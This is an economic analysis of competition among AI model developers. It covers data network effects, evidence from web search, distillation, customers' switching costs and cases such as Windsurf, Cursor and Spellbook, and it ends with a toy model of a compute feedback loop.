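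Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that almost any initial difference in quality eventually leads to one firm dominating the market. After that, neither firm has much reason to innovate. The smaller firm expects the leader to match any improvement at lower cost, so it stops trying to improve its product, and the leader can then save its money too.

Prüfer and Schottmüller acknowledge that this result depends on quality having no upper limit, because otherwise the leader would get stuck near the limit while the rival caught up. They also assume that only data from the latest period matters, which fits Cursor, which trains on reactions to its current model, better than a developer that stores conversations for years.

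The two models suggest that a lead in data would last only if data from some users improves the product for others, and more data keeps helping even when a developer already has a lot. Rivals must also be unable to get similar data or do as well without it. Finally, the product has to improve fast enough that a rival can't overtake it by other means, such as a better training method or more chips.

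### How much is more data worth?

In machine learning, error often falls as a power of the amount of data. If *n* is the amount of data, a simple version is:

error ∝ n^−0.1

Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−0.1, or 0.93, so the model makes about 7% fewer mistakes. Ten times the data cuts mistakes by about 21%. The exponent differs between tasks, and small changes in it greatly affect how much extra data helps.

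| Exponent | Error cut by twice the data | Error cut by ten times the data | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3% | 11% | About 1 million times as much |
| 0.1 | 7% | 21% | About 1,000 times as much |
| 0.3 | 19% | 50% | About 10 times as much |

With an exponent of 0.1, a developer with a tenth of the leader's data might make mistakes on 10% of requests, compared with 7.9% for the leader. If both then collect 1,000 times as much data, their error rates fall to about 5% and 4%. The leader still makes 21% fewer mistakes, but the gap has shrunk from 2.1 percentage points to 1, and many customers would no longer notice it. With an exponent of 0.3, the leader would make half as many mistakes as its rival, and the rival would find it much harder to close that gap with a better method.

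The formula also treats all data as if it were about the same task. Suppose one conversation in a thousand is about fixing a spreadsheet formula and one in a million is about an obscure customs form. A developer with a billion conversations a month sees a million spreadsheet problems and 1,000 customs forms. A developer with a tenth as many conversations sees 100,000 spreadsheet problems, probably more than it can use, but only 100 customs forms. If a model needs 500 examples to learn the form at all, the larger developer will collect them in about two weeks and the smaller one in five months.

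Hagiu and Wright describe an S-shaped learning curve, in which the first data improves the product only a little, the next data improves it quickly, and after some point more data hardly helps. A lead in users matters most when the leader has passed the first stage and its rivals have not. For common tasks, several developers may already have reached the last stage.

### What happened in web search

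Search engines are the best place to look for a data network effect, because each click shows fairly clearly which result a person wanted. Google also has about 90% of the market, so its rivals have much less data.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues tested this with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in *How important are user-generated data for search result quality?* (2023). Prüfer, who co-wrote the theory of tipping, was one of the researchers. Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries using different amounts of its click data, from 0.1% to 100%. Almost 600 people then rated a sample of the results without knowing which search engine had produced them.

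| Queries, by popularity | Average searches per week | Share of all searches | Did more data help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Hardly, beyond 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Hardly, beyond 20% |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Hardly, beyond 20% |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Yes, even at 100% |
| Bottom 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Yes, even at 100% |

Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular queries but worse for rare ones, which made up 74% of searches in the sample. Its results for rare queries kept improving as it used more data, up to all the data it had.

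The experiment probably exaggerates the effect on rare queries. To simulate having less data, Cliqz multiplied the number of clicks on each result by a fraction and rounded down. When Cliqz halved the data, a result with ten clicks kept five, but a result with one click kept none. A search engine with half as many users would still have seen about half of those single clicks. The 74% also comes from one week of searches by a fairly small group, so a query that Cliqz saw once might be common at Google.

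Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger challenger, Microsoft's Bing, in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches for each term built up. To separate learning from other influences, they counted only changes in the click rate that came from Bing putting a new result at the top. Each doubling of the data raised the click rate by roughly the same small amount. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

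A data network effect also requires better results to bring in more users. Allcott and colleagues tested this in a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. They paid some Google users to try Bing and secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for part of that group. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points. That fall could be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

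The researchers calculate from the two estimates that sharing Google's click data would leave its 88.9% share of the American desktop market unchanged. They call this result more speculative than the rest of their work because it relies on Bing's records instead of the experiment and assumes that new search terms follow the same pattern as old ones. Google's advantage came more from people's habit of using it and their low expectations of Bing than from its click data. A third of the people who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks chose to keep it.

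The two studies are compatible, because Cliqz had so little data that more of it made a visible difference, while Bing was already large enough for the gains to be small. Even on Bing, almost 39% of searches were for terms that came up fewer than 100 times in a year. Cliqz closed down soon after the experiment. In the published version of their paper, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) conclude that data sharing is necessary to increase competition in search but probably not sufficient.

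In July 2026 the European Commission ordered Google to start sharing anonymised search data with some rivals by January 2027 (AP, *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android*, 2026). Providers of AI chatbots with a search function can also apply for the data (Southern, *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, 2026). Google tried to remove more than 90% of unique queries from the data but failed (Rijo, *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries*, 2026). Klein and colleagues' evidence suggests that those queries would include much of the data a small search engine most needs. They are also among the most likely to identify someone, and Google argues that the order would expose people's private searches to companies they don't know.

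### Have language models followed the same pattern?

In 2023 it looked as if OpenAI might run away with the market. But by autumn 2024 many models had matched or passed its GPT-4 on a widely used test of general knowledge, as Asoni, Farronato and colleagues (2025), in *Contested Ground*, report. They think data feedback loops are weaker for language models than for search engines because a conversation is much harder to learn from automatically than a click. (Three of the four have advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases, and the fourth joined an Anthropic advisory council after the research.)

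Anthropic's rise is the clearest evidence that having the most users isn't decisive. It overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026 with about 40 million customers, while ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. The gap is smaller than the thirtyfold difference between these figures because Anthropic's count excludes people who use Claude for free, but it is still very large. If error depended only on the amount of usage data, and fell as a power of that amount with an exponent of 0.1, thirty times the data would give OpenAI 29% fewer mistakes.

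Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came after it switched to an opt-out policy in autumn 2025, so the extra data may have helped. Each customer may also provide more useful data, since a programmer who spends an afternoon correcting an agent reveals more than someone who asks for a recipe. Anthropic's success is good evidence that a developer can win without having the most users, but it doesn't show that usage data is worthless.

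OpenAI's lead among consumers has lasted much longer than its lead in model quality. In December 2025, ChatGPT still had 61.3% of chatbot use, while Google's Gemini had 14.6% (Abbott and Marar, 2026, *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*). A data network effect should have improved ChatGPT's models relative to its rivals' models over that time, but any such improvement was evidently small. Habit and a familiar name explain the lasting lead more easily, as they do for Google in search.

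Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further evidence that a developer can compete without having the most usage data. When another company runs one on its own computers, the developer normally receives no record of how people use it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that was reportedly as capable as GPT-4 for a tenth of the training cost. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were still only some months behind the leading closed ones. Their developers may get some usage data from their own popular apps, but most have far less than OpenAI.

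A developer with less usage data can use synthetic data, which models or other programs generate. For example, it can have a model write thousands of programming problems, attempt each one many times, and keep only the solutions that pass a test. Cursor had already trained Composer on simulated tasks, and real use improved it only slightly.

Models can get worse if they train repeatedly on synthetic text from earlier models, because mistakes build up from one generation to the next. Checking the answers reduces this risk, but a program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether a letter of condolence is tactful. Real users' reactions would be most useful for tasks like writing the letter, but those are also the tasks where users' approval is least reliable.

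A rival can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, in which it sends that model a large number of requests and trains its own model to imitate the answers. A million requests with 1,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output each would cost $44,000 at the list prices of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The answers reflect what the leader's model learned from its users, so the rival gets part of the benefit of their data without seeing their conversations.

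Frontier developers forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, and they can block accounts that seem to be doing it. Distillation copies answers but not users' reactions to them, and the rival still needs good questions. A rival that doesn't know that many people struggle with a certain customs form won't think to ask about it. Even so, distillation limits how long a lead in data can last, because the leader has to sell access to its best model to earn money from it.

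Distillation also makes it harder to interpret how close open-weight models are to the leading ones. If open-weight developers caught up by training on the leaders' outputs, usage data may still have mattered a good deal when the leaders first trained their models. The open-weight developers would have benefited from that data indirectly, later and for less money.

A developer may also need less usage data than its larger rivals have. Tencent's improved coding model learned from 50,000 examples, fewer than 2% of the requests its programmers made in a single day. A tool with a fiftieth of that traffic would get 54,000 requests a day. If one in twenty was good enough to use, its developer would have 50,000 examples in under three weeks.

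The number of users matters more when training depends on fresh reactions from users. Cursor can gather enough data for a round of training Composer in about five hours. With a hundredth of the traffic, the same round would take about three weeks. A small developer could still improve its model this way, but it would correct mistakes slowly and could try far fewer ideas in a year.

### Is data a barrier to entry?

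Competition authorities worry that they acted too late against Google and Facebook, and many want to act earlier on AI. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned that large technology companies control much of what AI needs, including "large stores of training data". The Furman Report, a review for the British government, concluded that data "may confer a form of unmatchable advantage on the incumbent business". *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (Manne and Auer, 2024) quotes both statements and argues against them.

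The authorities also worry about the future. Developers have already used much of the public text on the internet, and AI generates a growing share of new text. If good public data runs short, private records could become more valuable, and companies with billions of users hold the most. In search, the UK's competition authority saw what it called a "catch 22", quoted by Allcott and colleagues, in which measures to help people switch wouldn't work well until rivals had enough data to offer good results.

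Manne and Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics, an American policy centre, reply that the companies with the most data have often lost to rivals with less. Google overtook Yahoo despite starting with fewer users, and TikTok grew quickly despite Instagram's head start. Meta had perhaps the world's largest collection of real chats, yet OpenAI produced the first hugely successful chatbot. They also cite research finding diminishing returns to data, so having enough matters more than having the most.

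The chatbot example is weaker evidence than it seems, because messages between friends on Facebook don't show how people ask a machine for help and react to its answers. OpenAI's success suggests that data from one business doesn't guarantee success in another, but an authority could accept that and still worry about ChatGPT's own data. Better evidence against the authorities' concern is that several developers later caught up with OpenAI even though ChatGPT had far more users.

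Manne and Auer also argue that if data lets a company offer a better product, calling it a barrier to entry amounts to treating competition as a barrier. Hagiu and Wright's model gives this some support, because the firm that creates the most value in the long run wins even when data matters, but only if firms can lower prices to win customers. If both products have to be free, people choose the one that is better now, and an entrant whose product would become better later can't pay them to use it until then. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, so the objection is weaker for them than for businesses that pay by the token.

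Abbott and Marar, of the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, argue that entrants can buy, license or collect the data they need. They treat this as an ordinary cost of doing business, which investors have been willing to cover. They would call data a barrier to entry only if consumers would be better off under a law meant to fix the problem. Their argument is strong for books, news archives and web text but much weaker for usage data, because OpenAI has little reason to sell ChatGPT's conversations to Anthropic at any price. An entrant would have to get its own users, copy ChatGPT's answers or do without such data.

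Economists disagree about whether forcing firms to share data would help. In Prüfer and Schottmüller's model, sharing stops the market from tipping toward one firm, because both firms then face the same costs. They think sharing would probably benefit society if the data network effect is strong, though they can't say this holds in every case. Hagiu and Wright point out that an entrant who expects to receive the leader's data has less reason to cut prices now to win customers. If that entrant is already a close competitor, customers could lose more from the higher prices than they later gain from the sharing.

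For frontier models, the case for forced sharing looks weak at present. Several developers are already close competitors, so Hagiu and Wright's warning applies. The privacy risk would also be greater than in search, because people tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships at length. The case would strengthen if one developer's models began to improve much faster than others' and its usage data turned out to be the reason.

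### Agents' records and personal memory

Records of agents' work could give a developer a more lasting advantage than records of ordinary chats. Agents come across old software, odd internal rules and badly kept files that a developer would struggle to invent for a simulation. Tasks involving these are rare, and having more users helps most with rare tasks.

Small improvements also add up over a long task. If an agent makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps, it has a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without one. With an exponent of 0.1, ten times the data would cut the error rate by 21% and raise that chance to 45%. A customer who might not notice the difference in a single answer would notice it over a week of work.

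However, businesses produce many of the longest and most unusual records, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on those by default. Composer's small gain suggests that even the records they can use may be hard to learn from.

A chatbot that remembers a user's allergies, job and writing style becomes more useful to that person but not to anyone else. This within-user learning helps a developer keep its existing users but does little to attract new ones. To win over an existing user, a rival would need a model that is better by enough to make up for lacking this information.

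Hagiu and Wright find that a firm can earn less from learning about individual customers than from learning that improves the product for everyone. Customers know that they will get a better deal later if a rival has also had a chance to learn about them, so the winning firm has to offer lower prices to keep them. People who use a free chatbot out of habit may not plan that far ahead.

The advantage could be larger when a product learns both from its users as a whole and from each individual user. A new user who expects to stay for years, because the chatbot's memory will make it hard to leave, has a reason to choose the one that will improve most. If data from many users drives that improvement, the best choice is the chatbot that everyone else is expected to choose. Hagiu and Wright show that this can favour the established firm even if both products are free and nothing formally stops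 people from switching.

Companies face the same problem when a developer adapts a model to their work. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, points out that such a model improves as a company's staff use it, even if nothing they type reaches other customers. He raises the possibility of a rule letting customers take their activity logs to a competitor. Those logs would contain the first developer's answers as well as the customer's requests, so the competitor could also use them for distillation.

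## How dependent are businesses on the developer whose models they build on?

A business that builds on one developer's model can probably replace that model within a few months, and many businesses already pay more than one developer. They have less protection if the developer cuts off their access or sells a competing product. Windsurf, Cursor and Spellbook, three software companies that built on Anthropic's Claude, have each faced at least one of these.

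### What ties a business to one model

Software that uses a model sends it written instructions, called prompts, with every request. Models respond differently to the same wording, so a prompt that took weeks to get right for one model may work badly with another. A business that switches models can rewrite its prompts, but it then has to check that nothing else has got worse.

Spellbook, which makes contract-review software for lawyers, illustrates the work involved in testing a new model. A case study by Anthropic describes one of Spellbook's tests, in which a model reviews the same contract ten times with the same prompt and Spellbook scores how consistently it flags the same issues. If each review cost 50 cents, testing a new model on 200 contracts would cost $1,000. Paying lawyers $150 an hour to spend half an hour on each contract's results would add $15,000. Spellbook's engineer Jordan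 Weir said Anthropic had often been so far ahead that he "pushed a lot of features into the Anthropic bucket".

Agents tie a business to a model's developer in more ways than chatbots do. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists project rules, tools, tests, memory and workflows among the things that may stop working when a programmer loses access to a model. Anthropic offers to run customers' agents on its own systems for $0.08 per hour of activity, plus the usual price of tokens. An agent that worked nonstop would add only about $58 a month in hourly fees, but a customer who left would have to rebuild the system that runs the agent as well as replace the model.

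Large companies also have to approve a new supplier. A bank's lawyers and security staff will want to know where the supplier stores data, who can read it and what happens after a breach. This review can take longer than the programming.

Some customers have also agreed to spend a minimum amount in exchange for a discount. A company that has promised Anthropic $1 million and spent $600,000 saves nothing by moving the remaining $400,000 of work elsewhere. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic has been strict about further discounts once customers use up the tokens they bought, which has given OpenAI an opportunity to be more flexible. These commitments still cover only a small part of Anthropic's business.

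### What makes it easier to leave

The main developers' APIs work in similar ways, so connecting software to a new model is usually the easy part of switching. Routing services such as OpenRouter make it easier by offering many developers' models through one API and one account. A company can try another model by changing the model name in its code, or send simple requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one.

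Cloud marketplaces reduce the paperwork of adding a second developer's models, because some of a company's existing contract terms and security checks still apply.

Connections to other software used to be a bigger obstacle to switching developers. Connecting five models to twenty programs separately would take 100 connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created, gives programs a common way to offer their data and functions to AI systems, so each model and each program needs only one piece of software, or 25 in all. A customer can therefore keep its connectors when it leaves Claude.

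Open-weight models offer the most independence, because a customer can download one or choose among several companies that run it. For example, according to Sacra, the American company Fireworks runs Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on computers in the United States without storing customers' data. Patience (2026) argues in *Edition 15* that such models limit what the leading developers can charge even if few customers use them. This should hold for work that open-weight models do almost as well as the leading developers' models, but open-weight models give customers little bargaining power on harder tasks.

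### When does switching pay?

Switching pays if the savings exceed the one-off cost before the company would have changed models anyway:

time to recover the cost = switching cost / monthly savings

Suppose an insurance company uses a model to read 100,000 claims a month. Each claim takes 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens. The table uses spring 2026 list prices from The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*.

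| Model | Input | Output | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $50,000 | $25,000 | $75,000 |
| GPT-5.4, short requests | $25,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| GPT-5.4, long requests | $50,000 | $22,500 | $72,500 |

If the claims count as short requests, moving from Claude to GPT-5.4 saves $35,000 a month. Suppose the switch takes two engineers three months at $20,000 a month each, a security review costs $30,000, and the company runs both models for a month to compare them. Switching then costs $190,000, which the company recovers in about five and a half months. If its requests were long enough to be charged OpenAI's higher price, recovering that cost would take more than six years.

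A company with a tenth as many claims would save only $3,500 a month but need almost as much engineering, so it would take more than three and a half years to recover its costs. By then, both models would be long out of date. Small customers with complicated software may therefore be more dependent on a developer than large ones.

Small differences in quality can matter more than price. If each mistake costs the insurer $20 to correct, the $35,000 disappears once the new model gets 1,750 more claims wrong each month, or 1.75% of the total.

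A company can also save money by waiting for its current developer to release a cheaper model. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 costs a fifth less per token than Opus 4.6, so the insurer could cut its bill by $15,000 a month without changing supplier. Many companies may therefore find it easier to stay and use a rival's price to negotiate.

### How often do businesses switch?

Businesses seem to move work between developers often but rarely leave one completely. In their 2025 survey of business leaders, Asoni and colleagues found companies multi-homing, or using several competing suppliers at once. They think companies were wary after becoming locked in to suppliers of earlier technologies. But a survey of which suppliers companies use provides little evidence about dependence, because a company that spends 95% of its budget with one developer still counts as using two. Asoni and colleagues also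 have industry ties, which are another reason for caution.

Payment records are better evidence of what companies buy. Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026, according to data from Ramp, which provides payment cards and expense software, cited in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). The data covers only Ramp's customers and can miss models they buy through a cloud account. Anthropic could also have passed OpenAI without any company leaving OpenAI, if enough OpenAI customers added an Anthropic subscription.

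Cledara, which sells software for managing subscriptions, reported a similar change in spending a month earlier in *OpenAI vs Anthropic* (Van Leeuwen, 2026). The analysis is based on hundreds of thousands of software purchases, but these too come only from Cledara's customers. The company published it on its own site, and it also serves as marketing.

OpenRouter's rankings change quickly. In one week of August 2026, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens don't translate directly into users or spending. If a customer moves a job to a model that costs a tenth as much, the tokens stay about the same but the developers' combined revenue from the job falls by 90%. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than other businesses do.

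Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900%, meaning that the customers it had a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much. The figure counts customers who left as paying nothing, but fast growth among the rest can hide many departures. Retention would still be about 900% if customers who had supplied half of the earlier revenue had left and the others had increased their spending eighteenfold.

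Programmers appear to switch especially quickly. Bratton reports in *Anthropic's Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies moved to Claude Code in large numbers between late 2025 and early 2026, often from GitHub Copilot and Cursor. Then the chip shortage slowed Claude, and Anthropic tightened its usage limits. Weekly users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from about 1 million in March to 4 million in April. Asplund (2026), in *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, sees a repeating pattern in which the best model attracts more users than its developer can serve and some of them leave for the main rival.

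Customers can also spend less without leaving a developer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's customers were using cheaper alternatives to its most powerful model in August 2026. Anthropic keeps part of that business if they choose one of its own cheaper models, such as Opus 5.5, which costs 60% less per token than Fable 5.1.

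### Windsurf loses access to Claude

Windsurf made a code editor that let programmers choose among several developers' models. OpenAI was trying to buy the company in the spring of 2025. State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026) recounts that in June of that year, Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

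Windsurf's editor kept working with other models after it lost access to Claude, but programmers who wanted Claude could still get it in Cursor. OpenAI's planned purchase of Windsurf fell through, and Cognition, another coding company, bought it in July 2025. Windsurf then regained access to Claude, which suggests that Anthropic had objected to the expected buyer rather than to Windsurf's product.

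A developer may also be forced to withdraw a model. In June 2026 an American export order forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-software company with Canadian developers, sued the US government over the order (Stanciuc, 2026, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). A second supplier would help in such a case only if the order did not also cover its models.

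### Cursor builds its own model

Claude was the most heavily used family of models in the code editor Cursor, so Cursor paid Anthropic for much of what it sold. Anthropic then launched Claude Code, which competed for the same programmers. By February 2026, Claude Code had a revenue run-rate of $2.5 billion, compared with Cursor's $2 billion.

Cursor also had trouble matching Anthropic's prices. A $200 subscription to Claude Code might use up to $5,000 of compute a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute*. If that figure reflects API prices, Cursor would have to pay $5,000 for the same use, less any discount. The heaviest subscriber would cost Anthropic only about $750 if serving the model costs it 15% of the list price.

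Cursor responded by training its own models with a team of about 20 researchers. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, it compared several open-weight models and chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, describes two further stages of training. The model first learned from a large collection of text that was mostly code. It then practised coding tasks in simulated Cursor sessions, with rewards for good solutions. (Cursor separately trained Composer on how real users responded.)

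Cursor's model Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work. Cursor considered that score comparable to those of the leading models, and Composer 2 cost a tenth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.6. According to Sacra, Composer 2 helped Cursor reach a slight gross profit by April 2026, as did sending more requests to cheaper models. In May, the company's annualized revenue was $4 billion.

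Cursor didn't initially make clear that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi. It confirmed this after users found references to Kimi, according to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model had gone into the original Kimi. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it had authorised the use of Kimi through a commercial partnership with Fireworks.

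A customer with enough sales to pay for the work can therefore replace much of what it buys from a frontier developer without training a model from scratch. But Composer did not replace Claude entirely. Ding writes in *cursor's warchest, xai's redemption* that programmers in Cursor still turned to Claude for hard problems.

SpaceX, xAI's owner, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12. It would not provide its new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract allowed it to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI said it did not trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before.

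OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Cursor also needed OpenAI less than Windsurf had needed Anthropic. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its traffic (鲍, *OpenAI断供Cursor引爆编程AI洗牌*). Programmers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts to the editor, although Popular AI notes that this doesn't work for all of Cursor's features. European rules on switching cloud providers didn't protect Cursor, because they apply only when a customer leaves a provider, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*.

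Within hours, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown said the company would add compute to support Claude in Cursor. Anthropic gave no reason for continuing to supply Cursor. State of AI suggests two: the revenue Cursor brings in and the computing capacity Anthropic rents from SpaceX. If Anthropic had cut off Cursor as it did Windsurf, it would have been cutting off a company owned by one of its suppliers.

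### Spellbook moves its spending

According to Above the Law's *Anthropic Enters Legal Tech* (2026), legal software companies had long assumed that model developers would be content to collect API fees while others built products for lawyers. In February 2026, Anthropic released a legal plugin that could review contracts and flag risks, which is much of what Spellbook sells. That spring it added more than 20 MCP connectors to software used by law firms and 12 plugins for specific types of legal work, according to LawSites' *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI* (2026). MCP is an open standard, so it makes it easier for customers to leave Claude, but it also helped Anthropic enter their market.

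Spellbook then moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI, according to a November report in *Forbes* cited by Sacra. It could switch fairly easily because it already offered several developers' models and regularly tested new ones. The timing suggests that Anthropic's entry was the reason, but price or quality may also have contributed. According to Anthropic's case study, Spellbook was still using Claude extensively earlier in the year and had moved its contract reviews to a more expensive Claude model.

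Spellbook still competes with its supplier after the switch. OpenAI had hired Jason Boehmig, a founder of the contract-software company Ironclad, to lead its legal products. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI released Astra for Law, a model tailored to legal work, with 26 plugins from legal software companies. Spellbook now has two suppliers and can use each as leverage in negotiating with the other, but both compete with it.

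So far, competition from Claude may have helped Spellbook find customers. Its chief executive, Scott Stevenson, said weekly demonstrations for lawyers rose from about 200 to 450 after the news about Claude, according to Sacra's *AI Headlines Lifted Spellbook Demos*. But the extra demonstrations may not have led to sales, and some of those lawyers may have been comparing Spellbook with Claude. Spellbook acknowledges in its own marketing that Claude costs a fraction as much as specialised legal AI. Pajkovic (2026), in *Why Lawyers are Switching to Claude AI*, argues that Claude lacks some things lawyers need, such as data on typical contract terms and a live service for checking whether a court ruling still stands.

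### Why would a supplier compete with its customers?

When a law firm buys specialised software built on an AI model, the model developer and the software company each add a profit margin. A developer that sells directly to the firm can charge less and still earn more. Suppose a lawyer pays $100 a month for software, and its maker pays the developer $40 of that for tokens. If serving those tokens costs $6, the developer keeps $34. If the developer sold its own version for $80 and spent $6 on serving and $20 on product development and sales, it would keep $54.

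A developer with no rivals could raise the price of tokens and take most of the profit of software companies that build on its models. When rival and open-weight models are available, customers would leave if the developer raised prices, so selling applications becomes more attractive. Selling applications also gives the developer information about what users do with the answers, and protects it from a company like Cursor, which deals directly with programmers and can send their requests to whichever model is cheapest.

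However, the developer may lose more than it gains. In the example, it earns $3,400 a month from 100 lawyers who use other companies' software. If 30 of them switch to its own product, it earns $1,620 from them and $2,380 from the other 70, for a total of $4,000. But if the software companies respond by moving a quarter of their remaining spending to a rival developer, the gain disappears. The developer would do better if it also attracted new customers who never bought specialised software, and worse if companies in other industries moved their spending too, for fear of being next.

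Anthropic says it isn't trying to replace its customers. One of its executives, Mohiuddin, told Semafor that "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor". That is true, but Cursor kept growing partly by reducing its dependence on Claude. Some smaller customers have also lost trust in Anthropic. City AM's *Claude was the nice guy of AI* reports that its author's start-up used to rely on Claude by default and now also uses GPT and Gemini.

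### What contracts forbid

OpenAI and Google mainly restrict distillation. Anthropic's terms go further and bar customers from building products that compete with its services, according to State of AI. As Anthropic enters law, finance and office work, that rule could cover more of its existing customers.

Anthropic doesn't apply the rule to everyone. Cursor sells a coding agent and a model that compete with Claude Code, yet Anthropic promised it more capacity. But in January 2026 Anthropic cut off engineers at xAI, who had been using Claude through Cursor. In practice, the rule gives Anthropic a reason to end a relationship when it wants to, and customers can't easily predict when it will.

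Enforcing its terms can cost a developer revenue. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The estimate covers all kinds of violations, so it doesn't show how much came from competing products.

For a business that builds on a model, the notice period may matter more than the list of banned uses. The insurance company in the earlier example needs three months of engineering to switch models. Cursor had most of that time under its contract, while Windsurf got less than a week's notice. A company that sells software also has to consider what it has promised its customers, since Cursor's customers had no say in the contract that determined which models they could use.

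### How much developers depend on large customers

Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, though none supplied more than 10%. Their combined share fell to 21% in the third quarter, which implies it was about 29% in the first half of the year.

At the third-quarter rate, the average top-five customer paid Anthropic about $710 million a quarter. If serving such a customer costs 15% of what it pays, losing one would cost Anthropic about $600 million a quarter, enough to have roughly doubled its third-quarter operating loss. The effect would probably be smaller, because the largest customers get discounts and Anthropic could use the freed chips for research or other customers. Anthropic also has enough cash to absorb the loss, whereas a small software company that loses its main model may have nothing to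 sell the next day.

The largest customers are also best able to pay for a replacement. In October 2026, Meta and Microsoft were trying to stop their employees using Claude in order to rely less on outside AI (Hale 2026, *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude*). Both can offer staff their own models instead. Microsoft also sells Claude to its cloud customers and rents computing to Anthropic, so it could cut its own use of Claude and still earn money when other companies use it.

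## Does a lead in revenue grow by itself?

A developer that gets ahead could stay ahead without being better run than its rivals if its sales pay for compute, the compute improves its models, and the improved models sell more. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calls this cycle the compute feedback loop. The loop increases a lead only if the leader's extra money improves its models enough, and customers care enough about the improvement, to widen the gap in sales. OpenAI's early lead shrank for two years and then disappeared, so other influences have probably been stronger than the loop so far.

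### A small model of the loop

The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Two developers spend the same fixed share of their revenue on compute. The quality of a developer's AI is *a* times the natural logarithm of its compute, so every doubling of compute adds the same amount of quality. Customers then divide their spending according to the gap in quality:

next revenue ratio = e^(b × quality gap)

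The number *b* measures how strongly customers respond to quality. Because both developers spend the same share of revenue, a developer with twice the revenue has twice the compute, and the quality gap is *a* times the logarithm of the revenue ratio. The formula then simplifies to:

next revenue ratio = (present revenue ratio)^(ab)

The exponent *ab* is the feedback strength. Above 1, a lead grows with each round of earning, spending and selling. Below 1, it shrinks.

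| Feedback strength | Lead now | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2:1 | 1.41:1 | 1.19:1 | 1.09:1 |
| 1 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 | 2:1 |
| 1.5 | 2:1 | 2.83:1 | 4.76:1 | 10.4:1 |

With a strength of 1.5, even a lead of 1.1:1 would grow past 2:1 in the fifth round. A round could take a year or more, because a developer has to contract for chips, wait for them, train a model and find customers for it.

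Usage data raises the exponent. If quality also rises by *d* times the logarithm of the amount of data, and data grows in line with revenue, the feedback strength becomes *b*(*a* + *d*). If *b* is 1, *a* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.2, compute alone would reduce a 2:1 lead to 1.87:1, but adding data would increase it to 2.14:1. The evidence on returns to data suggests that *d* is small for most tasks. The amount of data also depends more on the number of users than on revenue, so this term should have helped OpenAI, which has a huge number of free users, even after Anthropic passed it in sales.

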